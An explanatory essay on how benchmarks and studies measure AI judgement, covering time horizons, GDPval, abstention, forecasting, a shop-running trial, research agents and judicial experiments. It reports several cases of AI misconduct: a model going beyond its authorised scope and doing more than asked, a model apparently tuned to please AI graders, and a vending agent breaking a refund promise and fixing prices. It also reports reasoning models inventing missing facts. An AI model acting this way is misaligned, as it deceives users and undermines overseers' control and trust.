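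That figure is too uncertain to rely on. METR says that it would need many more very short tasks to measure 99% reliability, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those that took 30 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond that. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with little improvement in the model, while the same tenfold rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes much more. METR (2026) also regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, and the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20% when it corrected a modelling mistake in March.

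Reliability matters so much because longer tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is about 37% (0.99^100).

| Chance of getting each step right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

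But agents can sometimes correct their mistakes. An agent that noticed and repaired half of them would in effect be right 99.5% of the time on each step, and would complete 100 steps 61% of the time. An agent could hardly finish a 16-hour programming task without catching many of its own errors, so success on tasks this long is evidence that models can tell when their work has gone wrong, which is part of judgement.

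Capability benchmarks measure some parts of judgement better than others. METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have results that a program can check. METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire, not by an experienced employee who knows the project. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graded on the quality of the whole result instead of what a program could score.

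The technology writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents completing far shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart suggests. The length of task that agents could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's internal work also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on the chart had implied. Staff may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold that figure down even if their ability grew. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR raised a similar concern about another measure in its November report on progress at Anthropic, warning that its main index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement.

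### Samples of professional work

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark scores AI work by experts' preferences instead of an answer key. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to turn their own work into tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts then compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. By March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 did so in 83%.

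GDPval tests how a system balances conflicting aims, since a good brief has to be thorough, short and persuasive. But each task comes with instructions and the relevant files, so somebody has already found the problem. The score also does not show how serious a failure is, just as a simple error rate does not.

AI systems look far less capable on the benchmark introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) than on GDPval, which came out in the same month. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents 240 whole projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including video animations, architectural drawings and computer games. Half of them had taken the freelancer more than about 11 hours. People judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of projects, and Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 3.75%. Both are well behind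 the strongest models of late 2026.

Neither the 83% nor the 3.75% establishes whether AI systems have judgement. Many of the failed projects contained damaged files, unfinished videos or drawings that did not match each other. A system with excellent judgement would fail in the same way if it had no skill at animation.

### Doctors' reasoning under uncertainty

Medical educators developed the *script concordance test* because exams with one right answer did not show how doctors handle uncertainty. As PCMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* explains, each question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds a new fact and asks how it changes the likelihood of that diagnosis or treatment.

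In the usual scoring, the answers run from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), and a panel of experienced doctors answers first. Suppose the question is whether a man's heart failure is getting worse and the new fact is that he sleeps in his armchair. If eight of twelve doctors choose +2 and four choose +1, then +2 earns a full point and +1 earns 4/8, or half a point. If the new fact is irrelevant, such as the colour of the armchair, the panel should choose 0.

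Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues put 750 such questions to ten leading models for their 2025 study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* The best model scored 67.8%, according to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*. The models did about as well as first- or second-year medical students and worse than senior residents and experts. They treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time.

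This test comes closer to measuring judgement than a licensing exam does, and models had long scored very well on licensing exams. But it measures agreement with a panel, which is not the same as accuracy. The result about irrelevant details also depends on the panel's view of which details are irrelevant, though doctors are less likely to be wrong about that than about a difficult diagnosis.

More recent models have improved. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports on a study of 21 models, published in April 2026. The models were increasingly accurate at a final diagnosis when they had full information about a patient, but still did badly at listing the possible diagnoses when they had little. The medical reference service epocrates adds that models trained to reason at length did better than earlier ones, but did not close the gap. The researchers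 tested models during 2025, so the strongest current ones may do better. Doctors use the list of possible diagnoses to decide what to ask next, so a model given complete information is relying on someone else having already made those decisions.

### Questions that a model should not answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models abstain when a question has no good direct answer. For example, a model can't tell an owner how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight. The benchmark's 20 sets of questions include more than 35,000 that have no good direct answer. Some leave out a necessary fact or are unclear about what the user wants. Others rest on a false assumption, depend on personal opinion, concern events after the model's training, or have no known answer. The sets also contain ordinary questions,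 so that a model cannot do well by refusing everything.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and measured how often each declined to answer when it should have. Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger models did barely better than small ones. The two models that developers had trained further to reason declined to answer 24% less on average than the versions without that training. They often invented the missing fact and gave a definite answer, even when their written reasoning included doubts.

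Training on problems that all have answers could explain this, since it never rewards a model for stopping. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) examined reasoning models' internal states and found signs that they distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to act on the difference. It also proposes a method that makes them abstain more often. If that is right, these models lacked the habit of abstaining, which developers can train.

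The findings have limits. A small language model classified which responses were abstentions, and its labels matched people's on only 88% of a sample. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and o1, date from 2024 and early 2025, and Gemini 4 Carbon's low rate of wrong answers suggests that some developers have since made abstention a priority. But admitting ignorance of a fact is easier than noticing that a question rests on a false assumption. In a refill request, that assumption may be the patient's belief that she still needs the drug.

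### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting results are the most favourable evidence for AI judgement. A forecaster gives a probability for something that nobody yet knows, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June. She has incomplete evidence and no set rule for weighing it. The Metaculus Cup is a regular forecasting tournament open to anyone. An AI system built by Mantic, a British start-up, came eighth in the summer of 2025, and an AI won in 2026.

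The scoring rewards calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Metaculus compares forecasters by the logarithm of the probability each gave to what happened. Suppose Ana gives an event an 80% chance and Ben gives it 60%. If it happens, Ana gains 100 × ln(0.8/0.6), or about 29 points, over Ben. If it doesn't, she loses 100 × ln(0.4/0.2), or about 69 points. Her forecast scores better than Ben's on average only if the true chance is above about 71%, so a system that was always too confident could not expect to win.

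Winning a single tournament takes some luck, and the total score favours entrants who answer every question and update often, which is easier for software than for people with jobs. A forecasting system also has much less to do than a doctor. Someone else has chosen the question, defined what would count as a yes, and fixed the date. The system makes a prediction but doesn't have to decide what to do about it, or consider that acting on it could change the result.

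The win refutes one version of the sceptical view. If weighing incomplete evidence without a rule takes judgement, and a machine does it better than experienced human competitors, then either the machine has some judgement or judgement requires more than weighing evidence well.

### Running a shop

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. In this trial, called Project Vend, the model chose the stock, set prices, contacted suppliers and answered customers' messages. It had one broad aim, to make money, and had to work out for itself which problems needed solving.

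An AI system running a shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold online for $15, it said it would keep the request in mind. Employees talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It was well able to do each step, such as finding a supplier or writing a polite message.

The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models with better tools and a second agent as manager. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. But the agent was ready to agree a price in January for a large delivery of onions later, until somebody pointed out that American law bans trading in onion futures. It also offered to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum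 wage.

A checklist can replace judgement when someone has foreseen the problem. It would have stopped the sales below cost, since every shop faces that risk, but few people would have thought to add an item about onions.

Profit is easy to measure, but it can be a poor guide to business judgement. In 2026 Andon Labs told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance in a simulated vending business. The model earned more than any before it, partly by promising a customer a refund and then choosing not to pay it, and by agreeing prices with competitors. Anyone who looked only at the balance would have thought it had better business judgement than earlier models. Its instructions encouraged this behaviour, so the result does not show how it would treat real customers.

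### Staying within authorised scope

An agent with real permissions also has to recognise where its authority ends. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Most benchmarks would not detect this fault, and some could give higher scores to a model that has it, because an agent that goes beyond its instructions may complete more tasks.

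OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi credits it with "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". He says it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, often does more than it was asked, and seems good at producing what an AI grader will like. This is one writer's summary of early reactions, which is weaker evidence than a controlled test. But if he is right that it pleases AI graders, it could score better on automated benchmarks than users' experience suggests.

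### AI agents as researchers

Choosing what to study and recognising when an approach has failed both depend heavily on judgement. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested both with a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the main research question from each of two papers and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up or remember the findings. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for use of the model, and further money for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

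The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. This surprised the researchers' collaborators. Of the 11 who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with hypotheses much like the original authors'. They tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data and gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their budget for the model unspent, although they had concluded in their own reviews that the papers were not good enough.

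The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The reviewers listed the most damaging faults alongside many minor complaints. The agents had therefore been told about these faults, but they treated all the criticisms as about equally important. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they needed to start again with better data.

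Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways on one of the papers, so the failures were probably not specific to one company's model. Neither model was the strongest available by the autumn. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the failures show poor judgement, a lack of creativity or a tendency to get stuck on early conclusions. More papers would not settle this without a clearer definition of judgement.

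METR reached a similar result using a different method. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR, whose staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first result is easier to interpret, because METR's staff design such tests for a living and would have a use for a good one, whereas philosophers disagree about which arguments are good.

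### Which judge was better?

People disagree about what good judgement would be for some decisions, such as the war crimes appeal in which GPT-4o followed precedent and federal judges followed their sympathies. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, used four versions of the case, pairing a sympathetic or unsympathetic defendant with a lower court's ruling that followed or departed from precedent. GPT-4o responded much as law students had in the original experiment. Posner and Saran tried and failed to write instructions that would make it behave more like the judges. They concluded that GPT-4o was "a formalist judge, not a human judge".

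A benchmark could use these cases, but its author would first have to decide whether a judge should show mercy. A Washington Post column, quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, says the result shows either the judges' fallibility or their "superior wisdom", and that these may be the same thing.

Posner and Saran's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) concludes that AI should support human judges and not try to replicate everything they do. In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), the law professors Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein go further and argue that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers, even to interpret the words of a contract. A defender of the model could reply that judges sympathise with some defendants more than others. A defendant who reminds the judge of her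 son may get more sympathy than one who does not, and following precedent protects the second defendant.

The experiment is small, with about eight judges for each version, and GPT-4o is an old model. A newer model might well follow an instruction to give weight to sympathy. It could then act as either kind of judge, and someone would still have to choose which kind a court should have.

### Is judgement one more skill?

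One reading of these results is that judgement is a skill like any other, and models are worse at it because developers have only recently begun to test and train it. Models once failed at arithmetic and long programming tasks too. Developers improve what they can measure, and each of these tests gives them something new to measure. The AI that won the Metaculus Cup and the shop that stopped losing money both fit this reading. So do the AI reviewers that found the right faults in the research papers, since developers might use such reviews to train models to do better research. But the reviewers' accuracy is unproven, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would also have got both right.

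On the other reading, tests cover only what somebody can score, and most of the judgement goes into writing the scoring rule. A person has to decide what is worth predicting before drafting a forecasting question, and has to see the danger before adding a line about costs to the shop's checklist. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so models would keep improving on the part of a job that people have specified and lag on the rest. As this reading would predict, METR's horizons rose quickly while its staff found no use for the tests that models designed. The argument is more about who frames a problem than about whether a machine has a mind, so it can succeed even if the philosophical objections to machine judgement fail.

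Evidence could count against either reading. The first would be less plausible if developers trained models on script concordance, abstention and running a shop, and scores rose on each of those tests but not on new ones. That would suggest the models had learned the individual tests rather than a general ability. The first reading would also be less plausible if agents' time horizons grew another tenfold and experts still rejected the agents' research for the same reasons.

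The second reading would be harder to defend if agents did well at work that nobody had specified for them. Shadow evaluations on 50 unpublished papers would be a fair test, with reviewers who did not know which versions came from an AI. If the agents' papers did as well as the human ones, and the agents had abandoned their bad ideas without being told to, it would be hard to maintain that they could only follow other people's specifications. Human researchers' papers are also scored in review, and nobody concludes from this that the researchers have no judgement, so it would be a weak objection that the test had turned research into something that can be scored.
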